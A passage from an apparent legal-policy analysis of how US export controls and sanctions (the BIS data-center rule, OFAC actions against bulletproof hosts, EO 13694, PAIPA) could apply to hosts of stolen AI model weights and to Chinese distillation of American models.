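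The Diffusion Rule supported the same conclusion more strongly, because BIS was by then writing specifically about AI models. BIS said the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on using even the most advanced models through apps or through programming interfaces, which let one company's software send requests to another's model. BIS wanted to keep the weights in a few secure places so that people elsewhere could use the models without holding copies. It was stricter about renting out chips for training, since the renter could keep the resulting weights.

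### A host in Malaysia with users in Brazil and China

Suppose a thief copies a closed American model to a rented server in Malaysia and starts selling access. The customers include a law firm in Brazil and a civilian engineering company in China. None of the customers is on a US sanctions or export control list.

The thief has exported the weights from the United States to Malaysia. The weights were EAR99 technology going to an unlisted company, so the export probably needed no licence. The Brazilian firm uploads a 40-page contract and gets back a two-page summary. The Chinese company asks for software to run a packaging machine and receives 600 lines of code. The weights stay in Malaysia, so neither customer has received the item that the thief exported.

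A licence requirement for China would not change this analysis, because the weights never went there. Before the repeal, a model above the 4E091 threshold would have needed a licence for both Malaysia and China, but the Chinese company could still have used it remotely without an export to China. The violation would have been the original transfer to Malaysia. A host that knew about that violation would have risked liability under General Prohibition 10 for running the model, whether its customers were in China or Brazil.

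If the thief let the Chinese company download the weights, that would be a reexport to China. Today it would probably need no licence either, because the company is civilian and unlisted. The Chinese company could then run the model on its own servers, and shutting down the Malaysian data center would not affect it.

Even without a download, the Chinese company could use the answers for distillation. An answer might also contain controlled information, for instance if the model had memorised restricted American technical data and repeated it. BIS could then argue that the host had exported that information, but this would not make the other answers exports.

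BIS has begun to close part of this gap for chips. BIS says that under a January 2026 rule, companies applying to export certain chips must list the remote users in China, Russia and several other countries, and the recipient must screen its customers. In November, BIS added licence requirements for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Neither measure treats a model's answers as exports or covers the Brazilian law firm, and a small Chinese customer would probably use too little computing power for the November rule to apply.

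### Whether to control access as a service

A customer who uses a program remotely gets much the same benefit as one who installs it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* made this objection to the 2014 opinion, arguing that a foreigner who runs the photo editor Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as someone with a copy at home does. The objection is even stronger for AI, since most customers want the model's answers and have no use for a huge file of weights.

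BIS accepted similar reasoning about chips in its November 2026 rule. If renting a chip in Malaysia can defeat a ban on shipping it to China, renting a model can defeat a ban on shipping its weights. Distillation makes this worse because it lets the customer keep some of the capability after the provider closes the account.

The first argument against controlling remote access is that it is safer than handing over the weights. Developers build safeguards into their services to stop models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and BIS noted in 2025 that these safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. A developer can also watch for suspicious requests and close an account, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights. If export law treated remote access and a full copy of the model alike, companies would have less reason to offer remote access instead.

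Ordinary users would bear much of the burden of a licensing system. An accountant in Nairobi can use an American model today without anyone checking whether Kenya needs a licence. The system would have to exempt nearly all such users, and the few who still needed a licence could lie about who they were or open accounts through a friend. Customers who disliked the checks could move to Chinese models, which would cost American developers revenue and give the US government less influence over how people use AI.

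BIS may also lack the legal power to impose a general control on access to models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items, and a service such as remote access is not an item. The act also gives BIS some separate powers over what Americans do, which support the restrictions on helping with weapons, but those powers would not reach a Malaysian company with no American staff. In November 2026 BIS avoided the problem by attaching its new requirements to the chips, which are clearly items. A general control on access to models would be easier to defend legally if Congress passed a law for it.

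The arguments against access controls mostly depend on the provider being a responsible developer. A thief may have removed the safeguards, has little reason to watch for dangerous customers, and adds nothing to American revenue. But a thief is also the provider least likely to apply for a licence. If Congress required one for every foreign user, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to build a large compliance system, while the server in Malaysia might keep running without one.

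A narrower approach would be to put closed weights back on the Commerce Control List, with a better threshold, without controlling remote access. Taking a covered model to Malaysia without a licence would then be an export violation, whoever received it. General Prohibition 10 would bar a host that knew about the violation from storing or running the weights, while lawful developers could keep serving customers abroad. BIS would still have to show that the host knew what was on its servers. It could try to do this by sending the host a written warning.

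## The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers of advanced AI chips have needed a US licence if they know that a data center in any country will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS made the change in an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the public can comment on it. The rule also removed the control on model weights and added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

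### How section 744.24 works

The restriction on data centers is in section 744.24 of the EAR. A seller or shipper needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced AI chips will give "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. China is the main target, but Group D:5 has more than 20 members, including Iran, North Korea and Sudan (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

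Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a data center in Johor, Malaysia. The data center has already promised them to an AI company in Shanghai. The server maker needs a licence, even though the chips go from one foreign company to another and never enter China. The EAR cover the sale because BIS kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

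The data center may also need a licence later, even if the servers don't move. If it bought the chips for a Malaysian bank and then rents them to the Shanghai company, it must apply for one itself. Morrison Foerster points out that this requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the servers second-hand.

The de minimis rule does not exempt American chips built into a foreign product either. A German company might sell Malaysian customers a complete data center, with its own generators and cooling, in which American chips make up 20 percent of the price. Normally that share could be low enough to keep the product outside the EAR, but section 744.24 still applies to the chips inside.

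BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a customer sees, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent 1,000 H100s for this purpose. The exemption depends on what the chips are doing, but the data center may not be able to see whether the shop also uses them at night to train a language model.

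Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions could cost a host that plans to buy more chips far more than its Chinese tenant pays, but they would matter less to a host that only plans to run its present servers until they wear out.

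### How many chips the threshold allows

Computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000.

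The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800) or about 330 B200s (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000). Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 of its newer chips, so five racks of B200s would exceed the threshold. The largest AI data centers have hundreds of thousands of chips.

A cluster at the limit is too small to train a leading model quickly. It can perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and training runs typically achieve perhaps 40% of the maximum, or 3 × 10¹⁷. At that speed, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old weights control, would take more than ten years. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the time.

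Running a finished model takes far less. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold the model with room to spare. A host could run 47 copies at once and stay below the threshold. It could also distill a model without exceeding the threshold, because the same cluster could train a small model with 10²⁴ operations in less than six weeks.

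BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent companies in the listed countries from using enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold is much better at preventing them from training models than from running them, and someone who has stolen a model has already skipped the most expensive part of the training.

The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A host that runs 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore together for a Chinese customer must count all 800, or 12.6 million TPP.

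The customer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected hosts, and each host would apparently be under the limit. Splitting up the chips seriously hampers training, which requires them to exchange data constantly, but it hardly affects running a model, because each copy can answer requests by itself.

It is less clear whether a host must add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the threshold as applying to power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Three Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would use 14.2 million TPP in total but only 4.7 million apiece. A cautious host would count the total. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the servers used by these customers from the rest. It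 also advises them to raise the counting method in comments to BIS, which are due by January 19, 2027.

### Who falls outside section 744.24

The table applies the section to a data center in Malaysia that already owns its H100s and knows who is using them.

| User of the chips | H100s | TPP | Licence needed under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company in Shanghai | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |
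| Its subsidiary in Singapore | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |
| AI company in Shanghai | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| Shanghai online shop, for recommendations only | 1,000 | 15.8 million | No |
| Brazilian company with no foreign parent | 1,000 | 15.8 million | No |
| The Malaysian data center itself | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Probably not |

Section 744.24 would not apply to the Brazilian company if it ran a stolen American model on 1,000 chips, but the Shanghai company needs a licence for the same number of chips even if it developed its own model. Other rules might still apply to the Brazilian company, for example if it were on the Entity List.

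The last row is uncertain because the section covers indirect access. Suppose the Malaysian data center runs a stolen model itself and sells the answers over the internet. If one Chinese company sent enough requests to keep 800 H100s busy all day, BIS could argue that the company was indirectly getting the chips' computing power. The host would reply that it was selling answers, not computing power. BIS would probably have the better argument, because the customer would be using the whole cluster.

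A thief could also avoid the headquarters test by choosing the right corporate structure. For example, an engineer from Shenzhen might personally own a start-up headquartered in Singapore. Because the start-up has no parent company, the test does not seem to cover it. BIS expects data centers to investigate any ownership or control by people in the listed countries, so a host that ignored the engineer's role would be taking a risk. But under this section, a Chinese owner does not by itself make a Singaporean company Chinese.

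### The five countries

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on where the chips are going. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sent there may end up with someone else. A supplier generally needs a licence to send advanced chips to a Malaysian university, even if no Chinese company will ever use them. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

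Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a building in Johor without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The American company would still need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to the firm in Shanghai, because the exemption does not remove the restriction on serving Chinese companies.

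These licences let BIS examine a buyer before the chips arrive, which section 744.24 does not. BIS could refuse a licence to a hosting company that had ignored a warning about a stolen model. It has less control over the chips that companies in the five countries bought before November 2026.

BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures against them, such as import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the US export control system. It could put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

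The threat to restrict imports is unusual for an export control rule. A tariff on Malaysian goods would hurt furniture makers and electronics factories that have nothing to do with AI, which gives the Malaysian government a reason to police the data centers. The threat could also make that government less willing to cooperate. Germany resented American threats against the port of Sassnitz, even though they targeted one company rather than a country's exports.

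### How the rule came about

BIS had been moving toward a control on remote use since at least May 2025. In a policy statement that month, it warned that selling chips to a foreign cloud company could require a licence if the chips would be used to train models for companies headquartered in China or other D:5 countries. But this applied only if the seller knew that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and a chip dealer would rarely know that.

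In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, and came with the checks on remote users. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies with data centers abroad, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Johor.

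Under the November rule, BIS also reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. A Malaysian host that wants to rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese company therefore faces no presumption of denial, even though the Chinese company may face one if it wants to own the same chips in Malaysia.

Congress was working on a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The act would let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export, reexport or transfer, so BIS could directly regulate the Chinese customer's connection to the chip. By March, companies were already getting legal advice on the bill, including Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill still needed the Senate's approval after the House vote, and the November rule does not rely on it.

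A scandal involving Nvidia immediately prompted the rule. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that operates data centers, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies.

Megaspeed said it took its duty to comply with US export controls "extremely seriously", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). It also said that Alice Huang had left in 2025 and had no current role, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left Firm In 2025* (2026).

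BIS released the rule four days after the resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the contents, because the rule is 132 pages, too long to draft in four days, and lawyers described it as long-awaited.

Whether section 744.24 would cover Megaspeed depends on what the company did with its chips. If it had shipped them to China, it would have broken older rules. If it had rented them to Chinese companies from Singapore, the new section would apply above the threshold. If it had used them itself, the section's application would depend on whether its ultimate parent was in China. The licence requirement for Singapore avoids these questions by letting BIS review the sale first.

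### The dispute over earlier deployments

The rule also made claims about the legal status of data centers that had served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims by BIS "significant but contestable".

Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips "to or for" a company headquartered in a D:5 country, even if its data center is elsewhere. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations in 2025. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters could have concluded that the requirement no longer applied. In May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance stating that the requirement had remained in force.

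The disagreement about rented chips probably depends on the meaning of the word "for". Suppose a Malaysian host bought 2,000 chips in 2025 because a Chinese company had agreed to rent all of them for five years. BIS could argue that the host bought them for the Chinese company and that the seller needed a licence. The host could answer that it owned the chips and that BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power was not an export. Wiley's lawyers support the host on the general point, writing that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing this kind of remote access.

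If BIS is right, General Prohibition 10 could apply to anyone who knowingly uses, finances or repairs those chips. In May, BIS reduced the immediate risk by telling "bona fide" data center operators that its guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. But this assurance lasts only "until further notice". BIS could withdraw it from a host running a stolen model, and the host might then be liable for using its own servers even if export law did not cover the weights.

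### Reactions to the rule

Some of the criticism in Washington was about who had written the rule. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury's involvement may help explain why BIS threatened to cut off hosts' future supplies, as a sanctions office might.

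China seems to have taken no countermeasures specifically against the rule by early December. The two governments had extended parts of their trade truce in November, which gave China a reason to wait. China could still use its April 2026 regulation on foreign jurisdiction against a cloud company with offices in China that turned away a Chinese customer because of the rule.

Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, seems to have said much more in public about the rule than Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data centers should comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) reported that he planned to notify 117 approved projects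 once the United States had officially explained the requirements, and that his government was investigating alleged reexports of chips.

The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls from businesses for better guidance on the licences. Analysts warned that closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

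On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). BIS did nearly the reverse, because American firms can avoid the new licence requirement for Malaysia and other investors cannot. If Anwar holds to his position, he is objecting to the central part of the rule.

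Five days later, Anwar told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the effects, because tens of thousands of jobs could be at risk. He had also raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong (The Straits Times, *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions*, 2026).

Malaysia also lacks the information it needs to enforce the rule. Johari told parliament that the authorities did not have proper records of who was buying advanced chips, and asked the United States for the names of companies importing them from Nvidia, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). BIS will learn some of these names from new licence applications and could share them, but a list of importers would not show who had since rented the chips or what they were running on them.

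## Sanctions on hosting companies, and cloud providers that obey them

BIS pressures data centers through the chips they need. OFAC can go further and block the hosting company itself, as it did in 2025 to Zservers, Aeza Group and Media Land, three Russian firms that rented servers to criminals. These cases are the closest precedents for punishing the host of a stolen AI model, though none of them involved one.

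### Hosts that served criminals

All three companies sold bulletproof hosting, in which customers pay the host to keep their sites up despite complaints. An ordinary host usually takes down a fake banking site, for example, when a victim complains about it.

| Service | US sanctions | Partners | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zservers | February 2025 | Britain, Australia | Ransomware gangs |
| Aeza Group | July 2025 | Britain's National Crime Agency | Password thieves, ransomware gangs, a drug market |
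| Media Land | November 2025 | Britain, Australia | Ransomware gangs |
| First VPN Service | July 2026 | Britain | Ransomware gangs hiding their location |

The action against Zservers was the Trump administration's first public sanctions announcement with allies, according to Baker McKenzie's *US, Australia and UK Impose First Coordinated Sanctions Under Trump Administration*. The allies' participation mattered because the Russian hosts had set up companies in allied countries. Zservers used a British front company, XHOST, which Britain sanctioned along with six Zservers members, according to the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*. OFAC's list entry, reproduced in *US Treasury Report*, lists the Netherlands as a second location for Zservers. Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam the day after the sanctions.

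Aeza, based in St. Petersburg, hosted the operators of Meduza and Lumma, programs that copy passwords from infected computers. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, the operators' targets included American defense contractors and technology companies. The Treasury found Aeza itself responsible for, or complicit in, the theft of intellectual property and confidential information, though it could have listed the company just for supporting the thieves.

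That finding would be hard to repeat against a data center that had unknowingly rented servers to a thief, but easier against one that had ignored several warnings about a stolen model.

### What happened to the networks

Aeza adapted to the sanctions in less than three weeks. On July 20, 2025, the security company Silent Push detected blocks of Aeza's internet addresses moving to another network, Hypercore. A public registry records which network runs each block, and the record can change while the servers stay where they are. eSecurity Planet's *Allies Sanction Russian Network Behind Major Cyberattacks* describes Hypercore as a British shell company. OFAC sanctioned Hypercore that November, four months after the move, along with companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan that it accused of helping Aeza evade the sanctions.

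Stark Industries, a host that the EU sanctioned in May 2025, moved even faster. Within nine days it had a new brand name, and a Dutch-registered company was taking over its infrastructure, according to the security company Recorded Future (2025), which concluded that the host had begun preparing before the EU acted. The successor firms were easy to identify because their registry records shared a contact address, but officials took much longer to make each new listing than the host took to open another company.

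Media Land apparently kept operating under sanctions without needing a successor. Baker McKenzie's *US, UK and Australia Jointly Sanction Russian Cybercrime Service Providers* reported that the three countries sanctioned it, a sister company and two of its key personnel on November 19, 2025. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* examined its traffic from January 22 to 29, 2026. The network still advertised about 2,048 addresses, hosted sites that imitated delivery companies, and scanned the internet for poorly protected devices, most often in Brazil. Some other network must still have been carrying this traffic, because a host cannot reach the wider internet alone.

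These findings show that Media Land survived, but not whether it shrank, because Team Cymru gives no figures from before the sanctions. Team Cymru also sells network monitoring, so it has an interest in presenting sanctioned hosts as a continuing danger. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) predicted that the measures would make it harder for criminals to plan attacks and profit from them. That may be true even if the servers stayed on, because the attention may have driven some customers away, though nobody seems to have published a count of how many left.

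The Russian hosts had little to lose in the United States. OFAC's entry for Zservers lists three bitcoin addresses, which suggests the company could take payment without a bank. Like Bank of Kunlun, these companies had built their business around customers that others refused.

Seizing equipment is more direct than imposing sanctions. European police took down First VPN Service's infrastructure in May 2026 with FBI support, two months before the sanctions, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026). A seizure would also work better against an AI data center than a listing would, because the chips are expensive and slow to replace. But it requires local police to cooperate, and it would not recover any copy of the weights the thief had stored elsewhere.

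### The Italian host that closed

In August 2026 the United States sanctioned Autistici/Inventati, a volunteer collective in Italy that had provided free email and web hosting to activists since 2001. Its servers held about 16,000 email addresses and 10,000 blogs (Reddick, 2026, *Italian tech collective Autistici/Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation*).

OFAC blocked the collective on August 26 under a counter-terrorism programme. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* presented the decision as a response to violent far-left groups, and the State Department alleged that such groups had used the collective's services to plot attacks. The collective rejects the accusations. Neither Italy nor the EU had ever accused it of terrorism, according to Domani's *Dagli influencer Maga agli hacker del Pentagono*.

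Two days after the listing, the collective's main web address stopped working. The .org registry, a non-profit based in Virginia, had apparently removed the name from the internet's directory, so browsers could no longer find the servers even if they were still running. Autistici/Inventati's *Press Release* (2026) noted that the registry had not publicly said it was acting on OFAC's orders. *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the collective had also lost its payment processor and its bank within a week of the listing. On September 6 the collective announced that it would close.

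An Italian hosting collective that the US government considered a supporter of terrorism closed in less than two weeks, while Media Land was still running after two months. The collective was easier to hurt because it operated openly, through a registered association with a bank account and an American-run web address.

A commercial data center in Malaysia would in this respect resemble the collective much more than Media Land. It probably has bank loans, insurance and a lease, and it needs to buy chips. If it knew a customer was running a stolen model, it would therefore have good reason to drop that customer before OFAC acted. Losing a web address might matter less, because a thief who uses the model only for its own research does not need a public website.

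### Executive Order 13694

OFAC could sanction the host of a stolen model under Executive Order 13694, which President Obama issued in April 2015 against cyberattacks. The order fits the case better than a counter-terrorism programme does, and it was the basis for the sanctions on Aeza. It does not depend on export law, so it could apply even though BIS has removed its control on model weights.

An earlier version of the order, quoted by OFAC, covered companies outside the United States that received or used trade secrets stolen by cyber means, if they knew about the theft and it posed a "significant threat" to US security, foreign policy or the economy. The January 2025 text in the Federal Register (2025) no longer requires the threat to be significant. It also covers any intellectual property or confidential business information, so OFAC could avoid an argument about whether weights still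 count as a trade secret after a thief has shared them. In June 2025 President Trump limited the order to foreign persons (Federal Register, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). This change doesn't affect foreign hosts.

The order offers several grounds for listing a host, depending on what it did.

| Conduct of the host | Ground for listing it | Does the text require knowledge? |
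|---|---|---|
| Runs the stolen model for its own business | Receipt or use of stolen property | Yes |
| Rents servers to a thief whom OFAC has not listed | Material support for the theft, or for the use of what was stolen | No |
| Rents servers to a thief whom OFAC has blocked | Material support for a blocked person | No |
| Belongs to a blocked thief | Ownership or control | No |

The second row covers a case that ordinary sanctions programmes miss, in which nobody has identified the thief. Suppose a company in Penang rents 16 H100 chips to a customer who gives a false name and uses the chips to sell access to a stolen model. OFAC could list the company for supporting that activity without first identifying the customer.

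It would still have to connect the servers to the theft. It would also have to show that the theft threatened the United States in one of the ways the order lists. For a leading AI model this should not be difficult, because the order includes threats to the country's "economic health".

OFAC does not need to show that a host acted knowingly, but blocking one that a customer had deceived would be a mistake. Other hosts would learn that checking their customers offered little protection, and they might turn away small AI companies in general, as banks turned away lawful Sudanese and Russian business. Warning the host first would be fairer, and a host that ignored the warning could hardly claim to have been deceived. OFAC can also take a company off the sanctions list if it changes its behaviour, so a listed host would have a reason to close the thief's account.

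### The first sanctions for stolen trade secrets

Congress passed a separate law on this subject, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which took effect in January 2023. The State Department first used it on February 24, 2026, in a case about stolen hacking tools.

Peter Williams, an Australian manager at an American defense contractor, stole eight exploits that his employer had meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. An exploit is a technique for breaking into software through a flaw, and these flaws had no fixes. Williams sold the exploits to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). An American court sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

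Under the act, the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and Special Technology Services, a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates. The department said Zelenyuk probably created the Emirati company partly to get around US sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The same day, OFAC blocked all three under Executive Order 13694, along with three other people and a second company in Dubai.

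King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) argues that the Emirati listing shows the act may reach foreign companies that benefit from a theft or facilitate it without taking part. That is a reasonable reading of the act, but the case offers it little support. The State Department listed Special Technology Services because Zelenyuk owned or controlled it, and did not accuse it of helping with the theft. That ground would not have covered an independent data center that only rented servers to Zelenyuk.

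The better precedent for sanctioning an enabler is OFAC's treatment of two of the other people it blocked, a Russian and an Uzbek. OFAC listed them for giving Zelenyuk material support, a category that includes goods and services, and did not have to show that either man had stolen anything. But its notice doesn't describe what they did for him, so readers can't tell how small a service would have been enough. OFAC treated the broker, Operation Zero, as responsible for the theft itself, much as it had treated Aeza. It did not use the order's ground for receiving or using stolen property, although Operation Zero had bought the exploits.

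PAIPA has its own provision for enablers, which according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50* covers foreigners who provide "significant" support for a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft is reasonably likely to cause a significant threat to the United States. A data center's operator could object that the theft was over by the time the thief rented its servers. The government could then cite another part of the act, which covers anyone who knowingly benefits from such a theft. A host that shared the revenue from a stolen model would benefit, and "knowingly" includes cases where the host should have known.

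The president must impose at least five of twelve sanctions on any company he identifies in the act's annual report to Congress, or issue a waiver. For Operation Zero and the Emirati company, the State Department chose measures such as blocking their property and banning loans above $10 million. Another of the twelve is placement on the Entity List. That would have mattered little to either company, but for a data center, losing chip supplies could be the worst of the twelve penalties. The act expires in January 2030.

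### The International Criminal Court and its email

When OFAC blocks a customer, American cloud companies must stop serving that customer. Many European institutions keep their email and documents with these companies, so the United States can disrupt an office in Europe without acting against any European company.

On February 13, 2025, OFAC sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. President Trump had authorised the sanctions a week earlier over the court's investigations of American and Israeli personnel. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

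Microsoft disputed part of this account, saying it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Its statement left unclear whether Microsoft or the court had switched off his email. Khan lost access either way, because the sanctions made it risky for an American company to serve him. Who switched it off matters more to other customers, who want to know whether Microsoft would cut off a whole institution on its own initiative.

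The effects spread as the United States sanctioned more of the court's officials. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that American companies, including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, had closed his accounts. Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. The sanctions disrupted a European's ordinary purchases in Europe because the companies were American.

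That autumn the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

### Nayara and the European sanctions

Microsoft has also cut off a customer because of European sanctions. On July 18, 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owned about 49%. Four days later, Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Neither American nor Indian law required this, but Microsoft has large subsidiaries in the EU that must follow EU rules.

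Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on July 28, and Microsoft, which also had a big business in India to consider, restored the services within two days. Telekom Deutschland had faced a similar conflict between American sanctions and a German court in a case brought by Bank Melli, but that case took years, while Nayara got its service back in about a week.

The episode suggests that cloud companies react quickly to any government that can seriously hurt them, and may reverse their decisions when another such government's courts get involved. For a stolen model, the host country could therefore matter as much as the sanctions. A cloud company would have little reason to resist a takedown that the local authorities supported, but might hesitate if a local judge had ordered it to keep serving the customer.

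### Fast compliance and European distrust

Microsoft saw the commercial danger before the reports about Khan's email. In April 2025, it promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its services in Europe, though it would have to obey the order if it lost.

Some governments have started to leave American software providers. By October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's systems. Denmark's digital ministry began replacing Microsoft Office that year, and in January 2026 France announced that its civil servants would switch from Zoom and Teams to a French video service by 2027. Sanctions were only one reason. Schleswig-Holstein made its plans before Khan lost his email, and all three governments also wanted to save money or rely less on foreign suppliers.

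So far these moves are small. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers about 15%. Office software is also much easier to replace than a large cluster of AI chips. American cloud companies will probably keep enough of the market for their compliance with sanctions to remain a powerful tool for years.

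Sanctions on customers of American clouds would rarely be needed against a stolen model. If Anthropic told Amazon that a customer in Frankfurt was running stolen Claude weights, Amazon would have strong legal and commercial reasons to close the account without waiting for OFAC. A careful thief would expect this and rent from another provider, so these sanctions work best on the clouds where a stolen model is least likely to be.

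The United States needs more help from other governments when hosts are harder to reach. It relied on Britain to act against the front companies of Zservers and Aeza, and on Dutch police to seize servers in Amsterdam. The Netherlands is also home to the International Criminal Court, whose officials the United States has sanctioned. Dutch officials can object to those sanctions and still help against ransomware, as they seem to have done so far. But they would find that help harder to defend at home if Dutch institutions came to see American control over hosting as a threat to themselves.

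## The 2026 threat to sanction Chinese developers for copying American models

As of December 5, 2026, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned any company for copying an American AI model. It came closest in July, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers. US officials accused them of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, rather than of stealing weights.

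### From Anthropic's complaints to the Treasury's threat

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar accusation in a memo. He argued that distillation let foreign developers release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

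In late June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Anthropic said the operators had used 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude over six weeks (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). That averages about 27 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might need, so most of the accounts could have looked ordinary individually.

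In mid-July Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 and published its 2.8 trillion weights for anyone to download. Moonshot said K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol but beat the other models it had tested. American businesses were already turning to cheaper Chinese models, which threatened American developers' revenue.

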